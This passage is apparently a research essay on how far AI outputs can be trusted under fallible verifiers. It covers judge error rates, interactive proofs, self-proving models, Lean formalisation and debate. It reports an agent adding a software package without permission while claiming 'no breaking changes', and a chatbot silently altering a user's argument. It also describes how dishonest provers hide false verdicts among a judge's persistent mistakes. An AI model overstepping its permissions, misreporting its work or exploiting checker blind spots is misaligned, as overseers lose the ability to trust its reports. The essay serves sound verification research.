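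| Coverage | the pieces of evidence each verifier relied on, but not the share of claims checked |

The record is strongest in its account of the evidence. *RAILS* ranks evidence by its source, from an agent's unsupported self-report up to a cryptographic proof. The parties agree in advance on a minimum rank, and the protocol ignores any verifier that relied on weaker evidence.

In the developers' main example, a coding agent fixes a fault in a payment service but breaks the rules by adding an outside software package without permission. A language model passes the work because it accepts the agent's claim of "no breaking changes". The protocol discards this verdict, since it rests partly on the agent's own claim. A human reviewer also passes the work and doesn't object to the package, but his pass counts because he relied on strong evidence. A simple program that compares the change with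 the rules catches the violation.

So the minimum standard removes verdicts with weak support, but it does not remove wrong verdicts. *RAILS* also acknowledges that an honest verifier can misjudge good evidence. In its synthetic tests, the protocol never released payment for defective work based on an agent's own report, whichever judge was used. It did not rely on such reports at all, so under a fixed high standard it also refused sound work that had no better evidence.

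The example's final record gives the loss as $200, with a 95% range of $150 to $300, but it gives the overall confidence as 0.92 with no range or supporting data. The five verifiers that counted had an average confidence of 0.96, so the 0.92 must come from unequal weights or another formula. The record includes neither, so a reader cannot recompute the figure.

*RAILS* keeps a separate reliability weight for each verifier, but this weight does not replace measured error rates. A single weight cannot distinguish a verifier that passes too much from one that rejects too much, and each operator decides how to calculate it. The published format is only illustrative, so an operator could add the missing fields.

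### Measuring error rates with labelled samples

Measuring a judge's error rate requires knowing which outputs were actually good. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts with a sample that has known labels. It estimates $a$ as the share of good outputs that the judge passed and $b$ as the share of bad outputs that the judge passed.

These two rates also make it possible to estimate $p$, which the value of a pass depends on. If the verifier passes a share $P$ of all outputs, then $P = pa+(1-p)b$, and so

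$$p=\frac{P-b}{a-b}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, with a confidence interval. If a verifier with the *TeamBench* rates passes 80% of an agent's outputs, the formula gives $p\approx 70\%$, and about 81% of the passed outputs are good.

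The estimate becomes unstable if $a$ and $b$ are close, because the formula divides by their difference. With the *TeamBench* rates, this division makes the estimate's margin of error about 2.3 times that of the raw pass rate. Uncertainty about $a$ and $b$ widens the margin further.

Small samples add a lot of this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. Those 3 errors suggest a false-match rate of 3.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The researchers used these results to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and accounted for the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the model's two error rates.

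*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect recommendations of products that were not in a shop's catalogue. The correction failed on one dataset, which had only three labelled examples of such products, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

The same study shows why a relying party needs both error rates, not just their net effect. Its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These largely cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. That is good enough for estimating how often a system fails, but an opposite error elsewhere doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict. The people who labelled the outputs could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have drawn them towards agreement and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

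Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier's false-accept rate is below 1% requires testing it on about 300 bad outputs, even if it rejects all of them. If one answer in ten is bad, finding 300 of them means labeling about 3,000 randomly chosen answers.

### When the population changes

A verifier's measured error rates may not hold for the outputs it checks next month. If the only change is that the agent makes more or fewer mistakes of the same kinds, $p$ changes but the rates $a$ and $b$ still hold, and the formula accounts for the new $p$ through the new pass rate.

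If the kinds of mistake change, $b$ itself may change, as it did when judges accepted more failed code fixes from more capable agents.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a fact checker passes 90% of correct answers from any agent, but passes 10% of the old agent's wrong answers and 30% of the new agent's, because the new agent's mistakes are more convincing. The old agent is right 87.5% of the time and the new one 85%, so the checker passes 80% of the old agent's answers and 81% of the new one's. Anyone who applies the error rates measured on the old agent to both will conclude that the new agent is right 88.75% of the time and is therefore better. They will also estimate that about 1.4% of its passed answers are wrong, when the true figure is about 5.6%.

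The remedy is to label fresh outputs whenever the agent, the checker or the type of question changes, and to measure each combination of agent and checker separately. This works when nobody has designed the change to defeat the checker. If a developer searches for answers that the checker wrongly accepts, no earlier sample can represent the outputs the developer selects.

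## Can a model prove its answer to a verifier whose error is bounded?

For some kinds of question, an interactive proof protects even against a developer who searches for wrong answers that pass. The verifier asks the prover unpredictable questions, and there is a proven limit on how often any prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted. But somebody must first define a right answer precisely and write a verifier for it, which is easy for arithmetic and very hard for a question about medicines.

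### Telling two networks apart

Take six points that form a hexagon, and six points that form two separate triangles. Every point has two lines in both networks, but no renaming of the points turns one network into the other. Mathematicians call such networks non-isomorphic. Large networks can be much harder to tell apart, and nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that two networks differ. Gozon and Tian describe a protocol that proves it by interaction:

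1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. It renames the points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the network it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier rejects if the reply is wrong. Otherwise it starts again with a new coin toss and a new renaming.

If the networks differ in more than their names, a sufficiently capable prover is right every time, so the completeness error is zero. If only the names differ, a shuffled copy of one network looks the same as a shuffled copy of the other, so the copy contains no information about the coin toss and every prover has a one-half chance of being right. Earlier rounds don't help, because the verifier tosses a new coin each time. The chance of passing all $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, which is about 1 in 17 million for 24 rounds.

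A false claim passes a round only through a lucky coin flip, so errors are independent across rounds by design, whereas an AI judge may make the same mistake every time. The verifier doesn't need to know how to tell the networks apart.

The method also works for many problems that don't involve networks. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the question) has an interactive proof. The theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one.

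### Training a model to prove its own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a language model to act as the prover for its own answers. They start with a task that has one right answer for each input $x$, and a verifier $V$ with soundness error $\delta$. A model $P$ is self-proving with failure rate $e$ if, for inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$,

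$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}[V \text{ accepts } y] \ge 1-e.$$

Here the model first gives its answer $y$ and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. The soundness error $\delta$ applies to every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows the verifier's code, whereas the failure rate $e$ describes one model's average performance on typical inputs.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. One of them, transcript learning, uses records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. The model learns to predict the prover's answer and its replies to the verifier token by token, much as a language model learns from ordinary text.

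The honest prover may be a conventional program that is slow but correct. Where no practical program exists, trainers can sometimes start with a solution and construct a problem that it solves. Suppose they want a model to produce a prime number $p$ together with the factors of $p-1$. Factoring a large number is hard, but they can choose the factors first, multiply them, add one, and test whether the result is prime. However, the model may learn quirks of this construction that do not carry over to real problems.

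Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives a number of transcripts that is enough to reach an average failure rate of $e$:

$$N \ge 4\left(\frac{C B_1 B_2}{e}\right)^2.$$

$C$ limits the number of tokens the prover sends, $B_1$ limits how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and $B_2$ limits the size of a good model's parameters. Doubling the proof length therefore quadruples the number of transcripts needed. The theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, meaning it has no false peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks generally violate this assumption, so the formula is more useful for showing that shorter proofs need fewer transcripts than for predicting how many a real training run would need.

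The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, does not need an honest prover. The model answers a question, interacts with a simulated verifier, and updates its parameters only if the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues first train it with transcript learning until it sometimes succeeds.

### An experiment with greatest common divisors

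Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. Its task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. As proof, the model supplies two further whole numbers, $z_0$ and $z_1$. For inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, the verifier accepts the answer $y$ if

$$y = z_0x_0 + z_1x_1$$

and $y$ divides both inputs. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is 1 and −1, because $212-159=53$.

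No wrong answer can pass this test. If $y$ divides both $x_0$ and $x_1$, it is a common divisor, and every other common divisor also divides $z_0x_0+z_1x_1 = y$, so none can be larger than $y$. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier doesn't need to ask any questions.

The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
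|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts that include working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The text of the paper gives 79.3% instead of 78.3% for verifier feedback. Feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run on transcripts with working took about 75 minutes. The working was the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem. The models proved more answers than those few steps would have solved, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

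On 1,000 questions, the model trained only on answers gives about 2 wrong answers, and the user cannot tell which they are. The best self-proving model gives 960 answers that are certain to be right and 40 that the verifier rejects, of which 26 are right. For a user who can get an answer from another source after a rejection, the self-proving model is safer despite its lower accuracy.

Finding a greatest common divisor is a very easy test, since an ordinary program can do it almost instantly. Each new task would also need its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model.

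### What an accepted answer is worth

The two error rates together limit how often the model can be wrong. Let $c$ be the probability that its answer is correct. The verifier accepts some correct answers and perhaps some wrong ones:

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{correct}]\,c + \Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}]\,(1-c).$$

The first conditional probability is at most 1 and the second is at most $\delta$, so the total is at most $c+\delta$. By definition, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-e$. Hence $1-e \le c+\delta$, or

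$$c \ge 1-\delta-e.$$

A relying party who sees only accepted answers needs a different figure, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. An answer is both wrong and accepted with probability at most $\delta$, and the verifier accepts at least a share $1-e$ of all answers. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{accept}] \le \frac{\delta}{1-e}.$$

With $\delta=1\%$ and $e=20\%$, the model may be wrong 21% of the time, but at most 1.25% of its accepted answers are wrong. This bound doesn't depend on labelled examples, as the value of a fact checker's pass does. The relying party needs only the proven soundness error and the acceptance rate, which anyone running the verifier can measure.

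This calculation assumes that the answers come from the model as measured. If a malicious developer submits only wrong answers, every accepted answer is wrong. But the verifier still accepts each one with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance that any of $n$ attempts succeeds is at most $n\delta$. With 24 rounds of the network protocol, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is at most 6%, and with 44 rounds it is at most about 1 in 18 million. Each time the number of attempts doubles, one extra round restores the verifier's protection, whereas a fact checker with persistent errors has no comparable defence.

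### How well current agents can prove things

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose agents can act as provers without special training. Their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, has 100 cases, 40 of which use interactive protocols from six families.

| Protocol | What the agent has to prove | Soundness error |
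|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | two networks differ, whatever the names of their points | $2^{-24}$ |
| Sum-check | a polynomial's values at all inputs of 0s and 1s add up to a stated total | below $2^{-50}$ |
| GKR, named after its inventors | a layered arithmetic circuit gives a stated output | below $2^{-49}$ |
| Circuit image size | a circuit can produce at least a stated number of different outputs | below $2^{-23}$ |
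| True quantified formulas | a logical formula built from "for all" and "there exists" is true | below $2^{-49}$ |
| Hamiltonicity | a network has a closed route that visits every point exactly once | $2^{-24}$ |

Five of the protocols never reject a prover that follows the rules. The circuit image-size protocol rejects one with probability below $10^{-10}$, so nearly every failure is caused by the agent rather than the protocol.

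Every claim in the benchmark is true, and the agent has one attempt and ten minutes to prove each one. In one case, the agent receives two networks with at least 1,402 points each. Only one of them can have every point coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An agent that notices this can answer all 24 challenges by trying to colour each shuffled copy.

GPT-5.6 Sol proved 24 of the 40 claims, Claude 5 Opus 18, Claude 5 Sonnet 13 and Kimi K3 only 3. Sol's average over three runs was 21. The scores are low partly because of how Shu and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given the solution method and at least one weaker model failed without the method.

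Many failures had more to do with procedure than with mathematics. GPT-5.6 Terra made procedural errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the protocol, in 45% of its runs. Practical advice, such as to save the verifier's messages, raised its score from 9 to 14. Explaining how each problem was constructed and giving a strategy for solving it raised the score to 22.

A weak prover gives the relying party fewer answers, but its accepted answers are still reliable. If a verifier with a soundness error of $2^{-23}$ accepted only 7.5% of an agent's claims (Kimi K3's success rate), an accepted claim would be wrong with probability at most $2^{-23}/0.075$, or about 1 in 630,000. The benchmark does not test this bound directly because it contains no false claims for agents to defend. The bound depends on the mathematical proofs of soundness and on the verifier software having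 no exploitable bugs.

Shu and colleagues also suggest a way to settle a question whose answer nobody knows. The agent tries to prove both the claim and its opposite, in separate sessions. If exactly one verifier accepts, the statement it accepted is almost certainly true. They have not yet used this method to score agents.

### Convincing someone who was not there

So far, the guarantee covers only the verifier that tossed the coins. A transcript of the network protocol proves nothing to anyone else, because the verifier knows every coin toss and could have written all the right replies itself. A dishonest developer and a cooperative verifier could produce a perfect transcript even for two identical networks. An attestation has to convince a third party, and there are three main ways to do this.

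The simplest option is to publish a proof that anyone can check, so that readers don't have to trust the developer or the first verifier. For example, the coefficients 1 and −1 prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, because 53 divides both numbers and 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. But many claims have no known proof that is short enough to publish and check.

For some protocols, the prover can instead compute the verifier's challenges from a hash of the claim and all the messages so far. Changing a message changes the challenges that follow, so the prover cannot choose the challenges freely, and a reader can recompute each one. Solberg's and Song's proofs of model runs use a hash this way. The method works for sum-check because its challenges are random numbers that the verifier can reveal as soon as it draws them. It would break the network protocol as described above,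 because the prover could compute the coin toss and simply report it.

As with Song's sampled proofs, the prover can retry in private until the hash produces challenges that it can answer. With a soundness error of $2^{-24}$, a cheating prover would need about 17 million attempts on average, which a computer can easily make. The Hamiltonicity protocol in MERLIN-BENCH is therefore strong enough for a single live session but far too weak for a published proof.

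The third option is to run the verifier inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the claim and the verdict. This suits the network protocol because the coin tosses can stay secret. The relying party then has to trust the hardware as well as the mathematics. Repeated attempts matter here too, since a false claim tried in 17 million sessions has a better than even chance of at least one genuine acceptance. MERLIN-BENCH avoids this problem by allowing one session per case.

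### Questions without a formal statement

All these guarantees depend on a verifier that somebody has written by hand and proved sound, which requires an exact definition of a right answer. Gozon and Tian give the example of a student who asks a model what to say to a professor. No function defines the right answer to that question, so a verifier has nothing to check the model's answer against.

The question about the two medicines has a similar problem. A pharmacist could replace it with a narrower one, such as whether version 12 of a particular database lists an interaction between these two drugs at these doses. A conventional program could verify the answer with no soundness error, but the proof would establish only that the database lists no interaction. It would still take judgement to decide whether the database is complete and whether its entries apply to this man, which is why some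 protocols let the verifier consult fallible people or models.

Even with a suitable question, the prover has to produce the right kind of evidence. In the general construction behind Shamir's theorem, the prover sends polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text that language models learn from. A model that answers typical questions well may therefore be poor at proving its answers.

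### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Mathematicians can often state their questions exactly, and by 2026 AI systems were writing long proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Like the proof for the greatest common divisor, a Lean proof is a single message that a program checks, and anyone can repeat the check. However, *Lean Atlas* (2026) notes that the checker does not test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Common mistakes in these statements include missing assumptions, mismatched definitions, and conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics.

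Subtraction is a simple example. For the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines $3-5$ as 0, because the type contains no negative numbers. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $a-b$ equals 0 whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. Someone who reads this as a claim about ordinary subtraction will believe something false, even though the proof is valid.

The most prominent case of 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof, in both written and Lean versions, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the system took 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and check it.

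The Clay Mathematics Institute lists four statements, A to D, any one of which would settle the problem for its prize. Mint reports that OpenAI claims C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B do not. A breakdown that depends on the force leaves A and B open. The headline "smooth flow can break down" doesn't distinguish these cases, so a reader has to compare the formal statement with the institute's wording. The Lean checker cannot make that comparison, though it is far less work than checking the 166-page manuscript.

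A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written version is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot a wrong argument for a true theorem about a polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument misstated how many times each root occurs. The chatbot silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof. An attestation that linked this proof to the user's text would be misleading, because the written argument is still wrong. The record should instead contain a digest of the exact formal statement, including the definitions it uses.

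A verified proof may also fail to explain anything. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. This matters to readers who wanted to understand fluids, but it is not a flaw in an attestation of correctness.

Wrong statements can survive repeated AI review. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that had passed several rounds of self-checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. Those failures at least warned that something was wrong. A mistranslated statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because the agent can prove it and no failed proof reveals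 the error.

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal a mistranslated theorem statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) asked an AI auditor to compare each formal statement with the original paper and to look for simple proofs or disproofs that would suggest a mistranslation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) includes a model prompt for finding errors in statements, with a separate category for problems that are ambiguous or impossible to formalise. These audits are useful, but they again rely on a fallible AI judge. If 2% of accepted proofs address the wrong statement, a soundness error of $2^{-23}$ barely reduces the total risk.

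The risk is greater if the prover writes the statement, because a dishonest prover can choose a version that is easy to prove and looks right. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and search for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality. For a task like computing the greatest common divisor, one review covers every pair of numbers the model will receive. In research mathematics, each new theorem needs its own review, and so would most questions people ask a chatbot.

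## Can a protocol stay reliable when some judgements it relies on are wrong?

Suppose the medicines agent claims that two drugs are safe together because it read 100,000 patient reports and found that fewer than 10% describe a plausible interaction. The counting is exact, but deciding whether a report describes a plausible interaction takes judgement. A pharmacist who wants to check the claim can read only a small share of the reports. That can be enough if the result doesn't depend on a small number of judgements. The pharmacist may even make mistakes, provided somebody can put an upper limit on how many and the result would survive that many mistakes, whichever reports they affect.

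Theorists model the pharmacist as an oracle, a function that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem does not cover computations that consult an oracle, because its protocol converts each step of the computation into polynomials, and nobody can write a polynomial for a pharmacist's opinion. AISI's alignment team argues that an interactive proof must work with oracles to be relevant to AI safety. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition that if any single wrong answer makes the result wrong, the verifier has to check every answer.

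### Debate with a fallible judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing claims in front of a weaker judge. For the drug review, one model could publish its verdicts on all 100,000 reports, and its opponent could challenge one verdict as false. The pharmacist would then read only the report for that verdict. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 version, limits both debaters to a practical amount of computation.

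*How to Avoid Debate* questions this approach's assumptions that the two models have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. A dishonest debater may also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Still, there is some evidence that the second model helps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate when two models debated than when one model argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time.

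The judge's own mistakes are a separate problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as correct by definition. Suppose instead that the pharmacist persistently misjudges 2% of the 100,000 reports, or 2,000. Even if an honest debater publishes a correct verdict on every report, a dishonest opponent only has to find one of those 2,000 and challenge its verdict. The pharmacist will side with the opponent, so a judge who is right 98% of the time could give the wrong result in every debate.

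The attack works because a single judgement decides the debate. The rules could instead require the opponent to challenge enough verdicts to change the result. If the honest debater found interactions in 3% of reports, a dishonest opponent would have to challenge 7,000 verdicts, and the pharmacist would uphold at most 2,000 of those challenges, or 29%. If an honest opponent challenged 7,000 false verdicts, the pharmacist would uphold at least 71% of the challenges. The pharmacist could tell the two cases apart by reading a random sample of the challenged verdicts.

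A similar limit applies to questions on which competent people differ. The correct answer is a share, such as "70% of pharmacists would call this interaction plausible", and the judge has to estimate it by asking several people. Suppose an error of $\delta$ in these shares changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. To keep that change below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the judge needs about 740 opinions on a disputed question if $K=1$, but about 74,000 if $K=10$. The number grows with $K^2$, so debate requires many more opinions when the result depends strongly on individual judgements.

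### One prover and a robust computation

*How to Avoid Debate* removes the second debater and instead requires the computation to be robust. A computation that uses $\ell$ judgements is $\varepsilon$-robust if changing any $\varepsilon\ell$ or fewer of them leaves the result the same on every input.

Some judgements depend on earlier ones. For example, if a report describes an interaction, the next question may be whether the patient took a normal dose. One changed answer can therefore lead to a different series of follow-up questions. If those new questions are answered correctly, the definition counts only the original change as an error.

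A rule that compares a count with 10% isn't robust, because one changed verdict can reverse the result when the count is close to 10%. The developer can avoid this by proving a stronger statement, for example that its list shows interactions in fewer than 3% of reports. If at most 7% of the verdicts are false, the true share must then be below 10%. But a drug pair with a true share of 5% gets no attestation, even though it meets the original standard.

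The protocol for a robust computation works as follows when all the questions are known in advance:

1. The prover carries out the computation and obtains the full list of questions and answers.
2. The prover and verifier run an interactive proof of proximity, which shows that a list is at least close to one that gives the claimed result. The verifier needs to read only a few entries.
3. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.
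4. An ordinary interactive proof shows that the prover sent the right questions for this input.

Suppose the claim is false. The true list of answers then gives the opposite result, and because the computation is robust, so does every list that differs from it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its entries. The true list is therefore far from every list that supports the claim, so a proof of proximity rejects it. Steps 3 and 4 prevent the prover from answering with entries from another list.

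For a soundness error of $2^{-\sigma}$, the verifier needs a number of oracle queries proportional to $\sigma/\varepsilon$. This number doesn't depend on the length of the list, so checking a million judgements takes no more queries than checking 100,000 if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. The bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power.

When there are follow-up questions, the prover could cheat by using slightly different lists at different stages. It therefore has to send a checksum of the answers at each stage before the proof begins. The checksums are long enough that only one list close to the expected answers can match them. With $d$ stages of questions, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$.

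A second version uses cryptography and needs only a constant number of messages. The prover commits to the list with a hash, proves that the committed list gives the claimed result, and opens $2/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries for checking. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 200 entries. A list with more than 1% of its answers wrong passes these checks with probability at most about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers this probability. This version is secure only against provers with realistic computing power.

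*How to Avoid Debate* also describes a protocol that needs just one query and no robustness, but its oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be encoded this way, as the tables in proofs of model runs are, but the verifier queries a random point, which usually matches no actual entry. A program can still evaluate the polynomial there, but a pharmacist judging patient reports couldn't answer, because there would be no report to read.

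It is not yet known whether many real tasks are robust, and nobody has tested the protocols in practice. The paper suggests creating robustness by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps less when a wrong answer to any one underlying question can change the result. For example, a contract with 100 clauses might pass only if every clause is correct. If 11 people judge each clause, six wrong judgements about the same clause can reverse the result, and those six are only 0.55% of the 1,100 judgements. With 101 people per clause, the share is still about 0.5%. At that rate, even a perfect judge would need about 920 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding a wrong judgement, so it would be quicker to read all 100 clauses.

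### What 459 checks can miss

The protocol rejects on any mismatch because it takes the oracle's answers as correct. A simple test shows what happens when they are not. Suppose 10.5% of the 100,000 reports describe a plausible interaction, and the developer falsifies 1,000 verdicts to reduce the count to 9.5%. It commits to the list, and the pharmacist judges randomly chosen reports. If the pharmacist never errs, 459 checks miss all the false entries with probability

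$$0.99^{459} \approx 1\%.$$

If the pharmacist errs 2% of the time, independently on each check, a completely honest list would pass 459 checks without a mismatch with probability $0.98^{459}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The test must therefore allow some mismatches. To pass honest lists 99% of the time, it must allow up to 17, but then the falsified list also passes about 86% of the time.

More checks solve this problem. The honest list produces mismatches at a rate of 2%, and the falsified one at a rate of

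$$0.01\times0.98 + 0.99\times0.02 = 2.96\%.$$

About 5,600 checks are enough to distinguish these rates with an error of about 1% in each direction. That is 12 times as many checks as a perfect judge would need, but still far fewer than 100,000.

Persistent errors are much harder to handle. Suppose the pharmacist always overlooks interactions that appear only in laboratory results, and 2,000 of the reports describe such a case. If the developer places its 1,000 false verdicts among these reports, the pharmacist agrees with all 1,000.

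| Pharmacist | Developer's list | Rate of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| never errs | 1,000 false verdicts | 1% |
| errs independently on 2% of checks | honest | 2% |
| errs independently on 2% of checks | 1,000 false verdicts | 2.96% |
| always errs on the same 2,000 reports | honest | 2% |
| always errs on the same 2,000 reports | 1,000 false verdicts, all among those reports | 1% |

The falsified list now looks more accurate than the honest one. If the developer falsified all 2,000 verdicts, there would be no mismatches, and checking every report would not reveal the fraud.

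### Building the judge's mistakes into the tolerance

A robust computation can still give the right result if its tolerance covers the judge's mistakes as well as the prover's. The tolerance it needs depends on whether the developer can find out the judge's answers.

If the judge is an AI model that anyone can run, the developer can be required to submit the model's verdicts instead of its own. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest list has no mismatches, so the test can reject a list at the first mismatch. If the list differs from the model's verdicts on 1% of reports or more, 459 checks detect this with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose the model itself is wrong on at most 2% of reports. Then, unless the checks missed a difference of 1% or more, a list that passes differs from the truth on at most 3% of reports. If such a list shows interactions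 in fewer than 7% of reports, the true share is below 10%. This holds wherever the model's mistakes are, and whether or not the developer knows about them.

The protocol is meant to avoid asking a human judge for 100,000 verdicts, so the developer cannot get them in advance. An honest developer has to submit what it believes to be the truth, and up to 2% of its verdicts will differ from the pharmacist's. A dishonest developer can hide another 2% of false verdicts among the pharmacist's mistakes. If more than 6% of the verdicts are false, more than 4% will still differ from the pharmacist's, and about 1,500 checks can distinguish that from the honest rate of 2%. The computation must therefore tolerate false verdicts in 6% of cases, and the list must show interactions in fewer than 4% of reports.

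Both calculations depend on the 2% limit holding for these particular reports. A developer who chooses the reports could select a set in which most interactions appear only in laboratory results.

### When the data themselves are noisy

*Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the prover and verifier each see a separate, imperfect copy of the same data, with random but persistent errors. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes the main results. If the honest prover's copy has no errors and the noise rate is known, there is a proof of proximity for every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. If either condition fails, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, some problems have no such proof,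 even within a simpler part of NC.

The drug review shows why it helps to know the noise rate. Suppose the pharmacist's random errors could affect anywhere from 1% to 3% of the reports. If the rate were 3%, an honest list would produce mismatches on 3% of checks. If the rate were 1%, a list with 1% of its verdicts false would produce mismatches on only about 2%. Any threshold that always accepted the honest list would therefore also accept the false one.

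Errors in the prover's copy cause a different problem. Suppose a computation asks whether the number of "yes" answers among 100 is even, and the prover has each answer wrong with probability 2%, independently. The prover will get the correct result only about 51% of the time, so even an honest prover may be trying to prove a false claim. The impossibility result goes further than this example, because a proof of proximity has to reject only data that are far from valid.

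The positive result may suit errors that don't depend on a question's content, such as slips in recording the pharmacist's verdicts. It fits AI judges poorly, because their mistakes cluster in particular subjects and types of answer. Couteau and colleagues use a harsher model, in which the two sides may disagree arbitrarily on a limited share of cases, but they apply it only to claims about averages.

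### People who check one step at a time

In the protocols so far, people only supply judgements, and a program does the verification. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who verifies a claim made by an LLM. The person could not have worked out the claim alone, but questions it through a series of small checks. For example, a conference organiser could test the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by picking one requirement at random and comparing the entries for the speaker and room it involves.

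Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the permitted rounds run out. The guarantees require a limit, for each round, on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and another on how often the person makes a mistake. The protocol does not measure these limits, so whoever applies it has to justify them.

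Suppose each correctly executed check passes a false claim at most half the time, and the person errs on 5% of checks. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 55%. One measure of the evidence is a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by $1/0.55$ after every pass. For a false claim, the expected score never rises above 1, so the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Eight passes are enough to reach 100. Zhang and colleagues use this type of argument to prove that their limit on false accepts holds whatever strategy the LLM uses, even if its answers influence the person's next question. To keep the limits valid, the person must choose a reference check, such as a random requirement, with a probability fixed before each round.

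The guarantee for true claims is weaker. The protocol accepts a true claim with probability at least equal to the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the LLM answers adequately and the person checks correctly. The table shows both guarantees for checks that pass a false claim at most half the time, assuming the LLM always answers adequately.

| Person's errors per check | Checks needed to keep false accepts below 1% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
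|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 100% |
| 1% | 7 | 93% |
| 5% | 8 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% |

The chance of accepting a true claim falls quickly with more rounds because one failed check ends the review. In this example, a person who errs on 5% of checks cannot keep both false acceptances and false rejections below 5%, whatever the number of rounds.

Many tasks don't have checks as informative as these. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, checking one at random finds the conflict 5% of the time. The organiser would need 90 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, although checking each requirement once would find it. Matrix multiplication has a more informative check. To test whether $AB = C$ for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, a person picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which is much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $C$ is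 wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

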